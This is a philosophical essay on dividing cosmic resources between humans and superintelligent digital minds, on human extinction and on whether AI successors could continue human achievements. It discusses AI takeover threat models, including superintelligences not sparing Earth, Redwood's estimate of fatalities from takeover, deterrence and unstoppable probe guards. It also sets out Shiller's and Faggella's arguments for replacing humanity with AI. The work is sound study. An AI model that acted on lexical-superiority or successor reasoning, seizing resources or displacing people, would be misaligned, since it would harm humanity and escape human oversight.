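Shulman and Bostrom compare their compromise, in which digital minds get 99.99 per cent of the resources and humans get 0.01 per cent, with giving everything to either side. For a total utilitarian, the compromise is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving digital minds everything. From an ordinary human point of view, they think it may be more than 90 per cent as desirable as giving humans everything.

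The second figure is a guess about what people want, based on the enormous wealth that digital minds would make possible. Most people want things like health, a long life, good company and something interesting to do. Someone who already had a planet to enjoy these things on would probably gain little from a second one.

The compromise is much less attractive to people whose wants never level off. For someone who thinks the future is better in proportion to the number of humans in it, a 0.01 per cent share is only 0.01 per cent as good as having everything. Someone who thinks human excellence is superior to any amount of machine excellence would object to digital minds getting even one star that humans could use.

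### What 0.01 per cent would buy

The world's total energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules in 2025, an average of about 19 trillion watts (Energy Institute, *Statistical Review of World Energy*, 2026). The Sun emits 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts, about 20 trillion times as much (NASA, *Basic Facts about the Sun*). So 0.01 per cent of the Sun's output would give humans about two billion times the energy they use now. They could not use it all on Earth, because it is more than 200,000 times the sunlight that reaches the planet, and the waste heat would kill them.

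Beyond the solar system, a civilisation from Earth could affect 20 billion galaxies, according to Moorhouse and MacAskill's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). A 0.01 per cent share of those would be two million galaxies. If humans asked only for the Milky Way, their share would be one galaxy in 20 billion.

Survival requires even less. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 billion watts would power everyone's body. The sunlight that reaches Earth is less than half a billionth of what the Sun emits.

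Yudkowsky does not find these figures reassuring. He is replying to people who expect superintelligences to leave us alone because the solar system is so big. If superintelligences surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap so that light still reached Earth would mean giving up less than half a billionth of their energy. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault can afford to send the money, but that doesn't mean he will. Likewise, a superintelligence would leave the gap only if it cared about something on Earth that needs sunlight.

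This argument is about what superintelligences would do, whereas the argument for the perfectionist utility monster is about which outcome would be best. But they are alike in that, however little sunlight a superintelligence would give up by sparing Earth, a world in which people keep that sunlight is better only if what they do with it is worth more than what the superintelligence would have done.

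### The same human share under four assumptions

Suppose there are 10,000 units of resources, and humans need one unit to flourish. A superintelligence can use all 10,000 units or leave one for the humans. The table shows what is lost if it leaves one, under four assumptions about excellence. In the second row, the machine's excellence from *R* units is 1,000 × *R*/(*R* + 10), which approaches 1,000 as *R* grows. In the last row, *H* is the value of everything in human life.

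| Assumption | Machine has all 10,000 units | Humans have one unit | Cost of the human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellence is proportional to resources | 10,000 | 9,999 | 0.01% of the machine's excellence |
| Excellence levels off | 999.0010 | 999.0009 | about 0.00001% |
| Only the existence of each kind matters | all machine kinds | all machine and human kinds | none |
| Excellence is lexically superior and always grows | (10,000, 0) | (9,999, *H*) | more than any *H* can make up for |

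If excellence is proportional to resources, giving humans a share slightly reduces the machine's excellence. Sharing is better only if humans do more good with their unit of resources than the machine would have done, and a machine that uses resources more efficiently than humans would do more. A total utilitarian would therefore prefer to give the machine everything. But when resources are abundant, the loss is so small that even a weak reason to protect humans could outweigh it.

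If excellence levels off, almost anything of value in human life is worth more than the machine loses. The humans could also ask for much more than one unit. With 5,000 units, the machine's excellence would be about 998, so an equal split would lower it by only about a tenth of one per cent. If excellence were proportional to resources, an equal split would halve it.

On the mere-existence rule, sharing costs nothing and adds all the human kinds of excellence, though a small human population would be enough.

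If the machine's excellence is lexically superior and always grows with resources, the machine should get the last unit too, however good human lives are. Even if humans took only a thousandth of a unit, the outcome would be (9,999.999, *H*), which is still worse than (10,000, 0). Multiplying the resources by a trillion would still leave none for humans, as long as the machine could use them all.

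Humans might be safe if superhuman excellence came only in whole achievements. Suppose each achievement takes 300 units of resources and there are 10,000 units in total. The machine can complete 33 achievements with 9,900 units, and humans can have the other 100 without reducing what it achieves. But this holds only if the spare units are certain not to produce another achievement. If they gave the machine even a one-in-a-billion chance of finishing one, anyone who compares gambles by their expected pairs would rank that chance above everything in human life.

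### What a limit on value applies to

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how close different futures would come to the best one humanity could achieve. On views that treat value as proportional to resources, a happy civilisation that filled the Milky Way would have only one 20-billionth of the value of the best future. But a much smaller civilisation might come close to the upper limit on views that cap value.

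But a limit on the value of the *whole universe* would make little difference to how we should share. The universe probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, so anything we add is a tiny part of the total. Suppose other civilisations already use a million units of resources, and the levelling-off formula applies to everyone's resources together. If a machine on Earth gets 5,000 of our 10,000 units, it adds about 50.2 per cent of what it would add with all of them. An equal split therefore loses nearly half the value the machine could add, almost as much as it would if value were proportional to resources.

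An equal split gives up little value only if the limit applies to the difference our own civilisation makes. Many people may find this natural, since they would still want great music on Earth even if someone in a distant galaxy had already written better music. However, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that views of this kind face serious problems. For example, such views can favour one gamble over another that offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of overall goodness.

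If the limit applies to good and bad things separately, a civilisation can get close to the limit on good things while the bad things still count heavily against it. In one version of this view that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe, a future that fills the affectable universe can lose more than half its achievable value because of a single star system's worth of bad things. What humans did with their share could then matter far more than its size. If they had two million galaxies and filled the planets of one star with factory farms, this might be worse than losing all the other resources they used. Shulman and Bostrom would include limits on the mass production of misery in any compromise, even if this left humans somewhat worse off.

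Moorhouse and MacAskill assume *continuity*, so their classification does not include lexical views. Under this principle, if one outcome is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the first and the third is exactly as good as the second. If superhuman excellence is lexically superior to human flourishing, and we judge gambles by expected pairs, no gamble between that excellence and an empty universe is exactly as good as human flourishing, so continuity fails.

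### Scarcity during the transition

For now, people and machines depend on the same planet. The Energy Institute lists data centres and AI among the new drivers of electricity demand in 2025. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* reports that several large technology companies have announced plans for AI data centres in orbit, where solar panels get stronger and more constant sunlight than on the ground. Moving data centres there could ease the competition for land and electricity, but at first the hardware would have to come from Earth.

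Even if there are enough stars for everyone, people and machines would both need the Sun first, because other stars are too far away to use soon. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, and that the next star is about 4.25 light-years away.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping humans alive would probably slow the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. It would probably use well under a billionth of their long-run resources. Even if this rough estimate is a thousand times too low, the share is only about a millionth, which someone who thinks excellence is proportional to resources could easily accept. On the lexical view, even a month's delay is unacceptable if it leaves the superintelligence with any less of the higher good.

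A promise of distant galaxies is also no use to people who can't survive the next few decades. Humans need food, water and a tolerable climate throughout the transition, which is when Earth's resources may be most useful to machines building their first factories. So an agreement to divide the universe needs to protect the Earth first.

### Who could make the agreement last

Shulman and Bostrom think it is easier to describe a future in which humans and digital minds both do very well than to stop one side from trampling the other later. Trade might not get people what they need. By the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but Yudkowsky points out that this assumes both sides continue to exist. When cars arrived, horses could still pull carts, but their work was not always worth the hay they ate. A superintelligence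 might likewise get more value from Earth's sunlight than people could ever pay for it.

A superintelligence that doesn't need anything from people might still keep an agreement with them out of fear. Suppose it has 9,999 of 10,000 units of resources and could seize the last one, but would risk a conflict in which it lost half of everything. If it compares gambles by their expected values, it should leave the last unit alone whenever the risk is greater than one in 5,000. This is true whether its excellence is lexically superior or just proportional to resources, because losing half its resources would reduce its excellence in both cases. But fear no longer protects people once nobody can threaten the superintelligence. It might still keep the agreement if it gives some independent weight to people's claims, since it would give up only 0.01 per cent of the resources, but it would not if it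 acts on the lexical view.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve the humans' share and would design later generations to want the same. They ask whether it would be wrong to engineer minds that agree with us, since many people would object to parents who fixed a child's loyalties before birth. They see two differences between the cases. A programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, whereas parents can leave a child's genes alone, and a digital mind might have no hidden desires for the engineered ones to suppress. But even if we have to choose some preferences, it doesn't follow that we may choose whichever ones suit us.

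Another problem is who would own the human share. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a plan under which superintelligence arrives only in 2040, and a supplement discusses how to govern space. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects that in the plan's epilogue, the distribution of wealth before advanced AI turns into permanent property rights over the universe. Some people buy up others' galaxies, and there is a permanent underclass, though its members are rich by today's standards. So a division that is generous to humanity as a whole could still leave most people with little power. *On Owning Galaxies* disputes the idea that people will be able to exchange AI shares for galaxies, because it doubts that their property rights would survive superintelligence.

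Enforcement would be especially hard across galaxies. If someone in the Andromeda galaxy broke an agreement with someone on Earth, the news would take about two million years to reach Earth. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) therefore proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent guard, powerful enough to control whatever colony the probe founds. The guard would enforce a short list of rules, such as respecting other people's property and not creating astronomical amounts of suffering, and otherwise leave the colonists to govern themselves.

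Forethought acknowledges that this plan could make bad rules permanent, and that a fault shared by every guard would endanger every colony. It would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only those rules. Such guards could protect the human share from other superintelligences, but people would then depend entirely on the guards. If the guards came to believe that superhuman excellence outranks everything in human life, nobody could stop them from acting on that belief.

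Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about space governance and making new global institutions explicitly temporary. That would give people time to correct mistakes, as long as nobody used the delay to seize resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that if whoever arrives first can claim resources in space, a tiny number of people might end up controlling them. They also see a problem with giving everyone alive an equal share, since some people would waste their share or use it to do harm.

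### What humans and machines could add to each other

So far, the human share has only reduced the machine's excellence, but each kind of mind might also make the other's existence more valuable. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be a *product* of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A future of happy, free clones could then lose much of its potential value because it would have so little diversity.

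For example, suppose we multiply the machine's excellence by 0.9 if it is the only kind of mind, and by 1 if humans also exist. The machine alone, with all 10,000 units, is worth 9,000. If the humans have one unit, the total is 9,999 before we count anything good in their own lives. The machine loses one unit of excellence to the humans, but the diversity they bring adds nearly a thousand.

Anyone who accepts this has to give up the view that value is strictly proportional to resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill explain that, on that view, each large enough parcel of resources adds its value independently of what exists elsewhere. But diversity depends on how the contents of different parcels compare.

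Another, more practical objection is that a universe of digital minds might be extremely varied without us. Shulman and Bostrom point out that some digital minds could differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's. Such a universe could also include detailed simulations of human brains. Anyone defending a share for biological humans would have to say what they add that these minds could not. Perhaps it matters that people live in ageing bodies and grow up with parents who were once children themselves.

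Relationships are harder to replace, because a friendship between a human and a superintelligence requires a human. They might teach each other, make things together, or enjoy learning what a very different mind is like. If such a relationship were as important as the superintelligence's other achievements, it could protect people even on the lexical view, because its value would belong in the first number of the pair. A friendship worth more than one unit would then make up for the unit that humans use. But a superintelligence might get about as much from our company as we get from a dog's, and few people would rank friendship with a dog among the best things in life, even though many would give up a great deal for their dogs.

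Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the possibility that owning a being with moral status is wrong even if it enjoys its life and wants to do its work. If so, a world in which humans owned superintelligences might be worse than a world with only humans or only superintelligences.

People might instead become dependants. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that superintelligences could let humanity survive and flourish within a limited share of resources without giving up much, as long as they care about us at least a little. It compares this to how humans probably wouldn't want to wipe out a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. The octopuses could live well, with their own art, friendships and discoveries, but they would have no say in what happened outside their part of the sea and would keep that part only as long as we let them.

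## Extinction as the loss of future achievements, and whether AI could continue them

People living as dependants of a superintelligence could still make art and discoveries of their own. If humanity died out, everything people might have gone on to achieve would be lost. For a perfectionist, that may be the worst thing about extinction. But this loss counts against replacing humanity only if nobody else could achieve the same things.

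### Peace, the death of 99 per cent and the death of everyone

At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greatest difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, but he believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

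In a world of eight billion people, a war that killed 99% of them would kill 7.92 billion, and one that killed everyone would kill 80 million more. If only deaths counted, most people would be right that the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars, since it would be 99 times as large. But 80 million survivors could start civilisation again, whereas extinction would end its future. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. If this possible history were a day, everything so far would have taken less than a second.

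In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. Extinction seems to differ in that no one would outlive the people who die. Philosophers disagree about why that matters so much.

Parfit described two groups who would share his view for different reasons. Classical utilitarians care about the happiness that future people would have had. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares about what Sidgwick called the "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and moral progress towards a wholly just worldwide community. This group would think extinction extremely bad because it would prevent the highest achievements, which matter most and would come in future centuries.

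Parfit expected the most progress in ethics. He thought that belief in God had held back moral reasoning, and that non-religious ethics was the least advanced of the arts and sciences because many people had studied it systematically only since about 1960. Progress in drama is less certain, since few critics would rank any playwright of the last four centuries above Shakespeare, though a billion years would allow many more attempts.

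If only the highest achievements matter, extinction becomes less bad once people have reached them. Suppose music peaks in the year 5000 and physicists complete their subject in 6000. After the last such peak, the loss of future achievements would no longer be a reason against extinction, however much people still enjoyed the music and understood the physics. A perfectionist who finds that absurd has to value the listening and the understanding as well as the original achievements.

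### Projects that need a future, and debts to the past

Future achievements can matter to people who will never see them. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live out their normal lives but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. He expects that many of their activities would seem much less worthwhile to them. For example, a researcher seeking a cure for cancer might see little point in continuing, because she would probably not find one in her lifetime and nobody would be left to benefit later. Scheffler thinks the effect would be similar if everyone became infertile, even though nobody would then die early.

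Some projects don't depend on the future in this way. In an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit discusses what he calls desires for achievement, or desires to succeed in what we are trying to do. A novelist who wants to write a masterpiece can fulfil that desire when she finishes it, even if the world ends a month later. Scheffler's argument is stronger for work that takes generations, or that people do for the sake of those who come after them.

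In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019), Simon Beard and Patrick Kaczmarek argue that even if everyone freely agreed to let humanity die out, this would wrong our forebears who sacrificed "life, limb and livelihood" for the good of posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. They suggest that someone who makes a sacrifice for another person's good entrusts that person with getting as much value from it as possible.

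Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's main criticisms in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) are that it is ambiguous what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice, and that the argument relies on an unsupported assumption about the benefits of coming into existence. A woman might emigrate and live in poverty so that her grandchildren can have an education. If they get one and live well, her sacrifice seems to have achieved its aim, even if they have no children. To say that extinction would waste part of her sacrifice, we might have to claim that later descendants would have benefited from existing.

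A perfectionist can sometimes explain why extinction would be bad without claiming that existence benefits anyone. If someone went to prison for the sake of scientific truth or a more just society, extinction would cut short what she made that sacrifice for.

### Shiller's case for artificial replacement

Sidgwick's list of ideal goods does not require that human beings achieve them. We can therefore add a fourth outcome to Parfit's three, in which humanity dies out peacefully after creating artificial minds that continue science, art and moral progress for the next billion years. If all that matters is that the highest achievements occur, this outcome is far better than the war that kills everyone, and it might even be better than peace if the artificial minds would achieve more than we would.

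In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, Derek Shiller argues that we should bring about such an outcome, though his argument is about wellbeing, not excellence for its own sake. He assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they wish, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and arbitrary prejudice. Such minds could fall in love, write novels and ponder the structure of reality.

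Shiller then defends the principle that we should greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations if we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who comes to exist. Most people accept that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by ruining the climate for future generations, even if different people would have been born otherwise. He argues that it is hard to accept this while rejecting his principle. When our choices determine who will exist, we usually can't make any particular future person worse off than she would have been, so we can only choose between populations with more or less wellbeing.

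He adds that if harms to future people counted and benefits did not, we could hardly adopt any major policy, because almost all of them do some harm in the long run. This is a good reason to give benefits some weight. But a critic could still give harms more weight than benefits, and so require a larger benefit before accepting a harmful change.

Since land, energy and raw materials are limited, Shiller concludes that once we can design creatures with significantly better lives than ours, and support them more efficiently, we should arrange our own extinction to make room for them. Humanity could die out gradually over several generations, without force or suicide, and its last members would have their artificial offspring for company. He says only that this would be the "good and decent" thing to do as a species, not that it is a strict duty or that anyone should be stopped from having children.

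To the suggestion that we could improve human beings instead, Shiller replies that it would probably be easier to design new minds than to repair bodies and brains that evolution did not make easy to fix. Even perfected humans would need food and space. If people value humanity for its diversity, he thinks that artificial creatures could be more varied than we are, and that a few small human communities would be enough to preserve the species. (Keeping those communities would be a very limited form of coexistence.)

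Scheffler's thought experiment suggests that even a comfortable extinction could take away much of what makes people's lives worth living, if their work seems pointless without a human future. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, offers a way to reduce this loss. He argues that creating artificial offspring with a mix of human and non-human qualities could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die.

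The prospect of AI continuing our work after extinction would comfort some people more than others. A mathematician could hope that artificial minds would read her papers and prove her conjectures. A cancer researcher would get much less comfort. She might be glad that artificial minds would continue to study cells, but she is trying to help people with bodies that get cancer, and they would be gone.

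Shiller compares our attachment to our own species to biases in favour of one's own sex or race. Some of that attachment may be a bias of this kind. But Mozart's admirers can regret the loss of his music even if something equally good replaces it, and that doesn't make them prejudiced against other composers. Someone might care about humanity in the same way without thinking that an artificial mind's interests count for less.

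### Faggella's worthy successor

In a June 2025 WIRED report, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella says that advanced AI should have the "moral aim" of creating an intelligence so powerful and wise that you would "gladly prefer" that it, rather than humanity, determine the future path of life. About a hundred people attended his symposium on this idea in San Francisco. He told the reporter that the event was about a "posthuman transition", not about AI that forever serves as humanity's tool.

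In *Joscha Bach*, an interview with the cognitive scientist, Faggella presents his podcast series as a search for the posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future". In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) reports that Faggella argues we have a duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro once held a similar view but now rejects it. He also reports that Faggella talks about "potentia", which Shapiro takes to mean something like the spark of life, though he is not sure he has understood the term correctly.

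Shiller requires that our successors live well, while Faggella requires that a successor deserve its authority. Contented digital minds with poor judgement might meet only Shiller's requirement, and a wise and powerful but miserable mind might meet only Faggella's.

Faggella's test also depends on what the person applying it knows. Someone might gladly hand over the future to a machine because it flattered her, or because she wrongly believed it had feelings. To decide whether her preference was reasonable, we need to know what a successor must be like for the best things in life to continue in it.

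### Consciousness

If machines without consciousness replaced us and filled the galaxy with symphonies, nobody would hear the music. Requiring a successor to be conscious rules out every system that produces great works without experiencing anything, but it still allows a conscious successor that makes nothing of value.

Shiller admits that the possibility of conscious machines may be his most controversial assumption. He suggests that if artificial neurons can do the work of natural ones, people will be able to build creatures that behave as we do. We would then be under considerable pressure to believe that they have experiences. He thinks it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether they do. But he warns opponents of replacement not to rely on this doubt alone, because a better understanding of the mind might remove it.

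How certain we need to be about an AI successor depends on what will happen if we don't create it. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that human beings collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them from extinction. They consider a successor that could preserve and hand down that value only for a case where something like climate change or an incurable virus brings humanity close to extinction.

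Suppose a possible successor to humanity has a one-in-ten chance of being conscious and, if conscious, would achieve five times as much as humanity would. Its expected achievement is then half of ours. If humanity is about to die out, half is much better than nothing, as long as the successor is unlikely to suffer. But replacing humanity when it could continue would lose half the expected achievement. So evidence that justifies creating a backup may be far too weak to justify a replacement.

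### Effort against difficulty

In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that an achievement requires a difficult process that competently brings about its product, and she explains difficulty in terms of effort. Walking across a room is not an achievement for most adults, but it may be a considerable one for somebody recovering from a stroke. On this account, solving every open problem in mathematics would not be an achievement for a machine that did it without effort.

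Shiller grants that obstacles can make a life better, but replies that designers could give artificial creatures whatever obstacles were good for them. They could make creatures that die, have gambling problems, or long for romantic love and usually fail to find it because of their own insecurities. He thinks it very unlikely that humans happen to have exactly the right amount of difficulty in their lives. Nobody feels lucky to be susceptible to cancer, and parents don't teach their children to handle money badly so that they will value solvency more later.

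This reply shows that a successor could face difficulties, but not that it would exert itself to overcome them. A chess program that searches for an hour uses more electricity than one that searches for a second, but that doesn't mean it tries harder. If only an agent with a will can make an effort, long computations are not evidence of effort.

The condition would also exclude too much if we applied it to every kind of excellence. If Mozart composed as easily as legend has it, his operas took less effort than many that nobody now performs. They might then be smaller achievements, but they would be no less beautiful. Parfit notes that George Eliot was always dissatisfied with what she had achieved, and that the struggle to achieve can be an ordeal instead of its own reward. We may admire her more for going on, but *Middlemarch* would still be a great novel if she had found it easy to write.

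Effort is therefore more plausible as a requirement for achievement than for all of the best things in life. A successor that found everything easy might lack achievements, but it could still love its friends and understand why a theorem is true.

### Understanding and output

A proof can exist without anyone understanding it. A simple program could list every possible string of symbols and check whether each one was a valid proof. Given unlimited time, it would find a proof of every theorem that can be proved in a given formal system, without understanding any of them. If this program were humanity's only successor, it would still produce new proofs, but no one would understand them. A condition that requires understanding as well as output would exclude the program.

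No real machine could work like this, because fifty symbols can form about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of a thousand symbols, far too many to list. A system that finds long proofs must be much more selective, so its success is some evidence that it has picked up patterns in mathematics. Some people would already call that understanding, while others would want the system to explain the result in several ways, apply it to new problems, and tell a deep theorem from a trivial one.

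Checking that a proof is correct would not settle whether AI could continue human achievements in mathematics. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. A successful check shows only that the formal statement follows from the assumptions. People still have to judge whether the statement matches the original problem and whether the result is new or important. Lean also does not check whether the person or machine that produced the proof understood why the theorem was true.

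A result also doesn't show who deserves credit for it. Suppose biologists give an AI system their notes on an enzyme, and the system correctly explains how the enzyme works. If the notes already contained the explanation, the system added little. If they contained only puzzling measurements and the system worked out what these meant, it contributed a great deal. The enzyme would be the same in either case, so nobody could settle the question by studying it.

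If what matters is excellence in someone's life, it makes a great difference whether anyone understood a discovery or achieved it. A patient who takes a new drug has no reason to care who discovered it, but this doesn't show that credit matters only to the scientists. The drug matters here because it makes her healthy, which is a benefit to her and not one of Sidgwick's ideal goods.

On Parfit's account of desires for achievement, a scientist who wants to make a fundamental discovery may be delighted when a colleague makes it first, but she has not got what she wanted. Parfit adds that people sometimes want recognition only because they couldn't otherwise be sure they had succeeded. A scientist who worked closely with an AI system might doubt that she had succeeded even if everyone praised her, because she might not know how much of the insight was her own.

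A machine that produced proofs without understanding them could still make the world more excellent if human mathematicians studied its work. Someone who spent a year on one of its proofs might come to understand a part of mathematics that nobody had understood before. In that case, the machine's results would give perfectionists a reason to keep the mathematicians rather than replace them.

### Continuity with human projects

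Suppose astronomers learned that a civilisation in a distant galaxy would eventually discover and create everything that humanity would. If only the highest achievements matter, or only that each kind of achievement exists, our extinction would then be no loss. Most people would still regret it. Someone who adds up achievements can partly explain why, because the total is greater with ours than with the aliens' alone. But she has no reason to care whether the additional achievements continue what humans have begun or belong to an unrelated history.

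The philosopher Jonathan Bennett wrote in 1978 that it would be a shame if humanity's story stopped soon, because it had been exciting and included long-term endeavours that were not yet complete. For someone who agrees with him, a worthy successor would have to take up at least some of those endeavours. This condition rules out a brilliant artificial civilisation that took no interest in anything people had done.

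It does not rule out artificial minds in general. A mind that learned from human books and music might know Euclid and Bach better than most of us, and might want to solve problems that human mathematicians left open. Such a mind could be closer to our intellectual history than a human child who grew up without education.

*"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) distinguishes AI successors from successors who are transformed human beings. "AI successionism" usually refers to the view that AI is humanity's rightful heir and should take over, even if we go extinct. Torres objects that the term hides how many people in Silicon Valley reject this view but still want posthumans to replace our species. They want these posthumans to be transformed humans, who might have merged with machines or uploaded their minds to computers.

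Uploaded people would satisfy the continuity condition very well if they were conscious and kept their memories and aims. But if only a few thousand people uploaded themselves and the rest of humanity died out, those few might continue their own novels and theories while whole languages and musical traditions disappeared with the people who had kept them alive.

Forethought doubts that continuity is a special problem for AI, because values will probably change dramatically over long periods anyway. Our distant human descendants might have aims as strange to us as a machine's. Forethought also suggests a compromise in which present values govern the region of space around us, while distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. It would then matter less whether the minds in those distant regions shared our projects.

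Forethought is probably right about how far human values will drift. A medieval monk would find much of modern science bewildering and some of modern art offensive. But the people who gradually moved away from his values had usually learned them first, and many could have explained why they changed their minds. Someone who cares about continuity might require only that a successor's aims develop from ours in a similar way. A mind that began with human aims and revised them after long argument could meet this requirement, but one whose designers gave it unrelated aims from the start could not, even if it wrote better symphonies.

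How a successor takes over also matters. Suppose a superintelligence killed everyone and then finished our mathematics. It would have continued one of humanity's projects but begun its rule with a terrible injustice, and progress towards a wholly just community is one of the ideal goods. If Beard and Kaczmarek are right that the dead can have complaints, the people who gave their lives for that kind of progress would have a strong one.

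Shiller's proposal avoids this objection because it excludes force. But some human projects would fail even if humanity were replaced peacefully. If humanity gradually died out, nobody would suffer from malaria any more, but this would not fulfil the aim of people who have spent their lives fighting the disease, which is to keep children alive.
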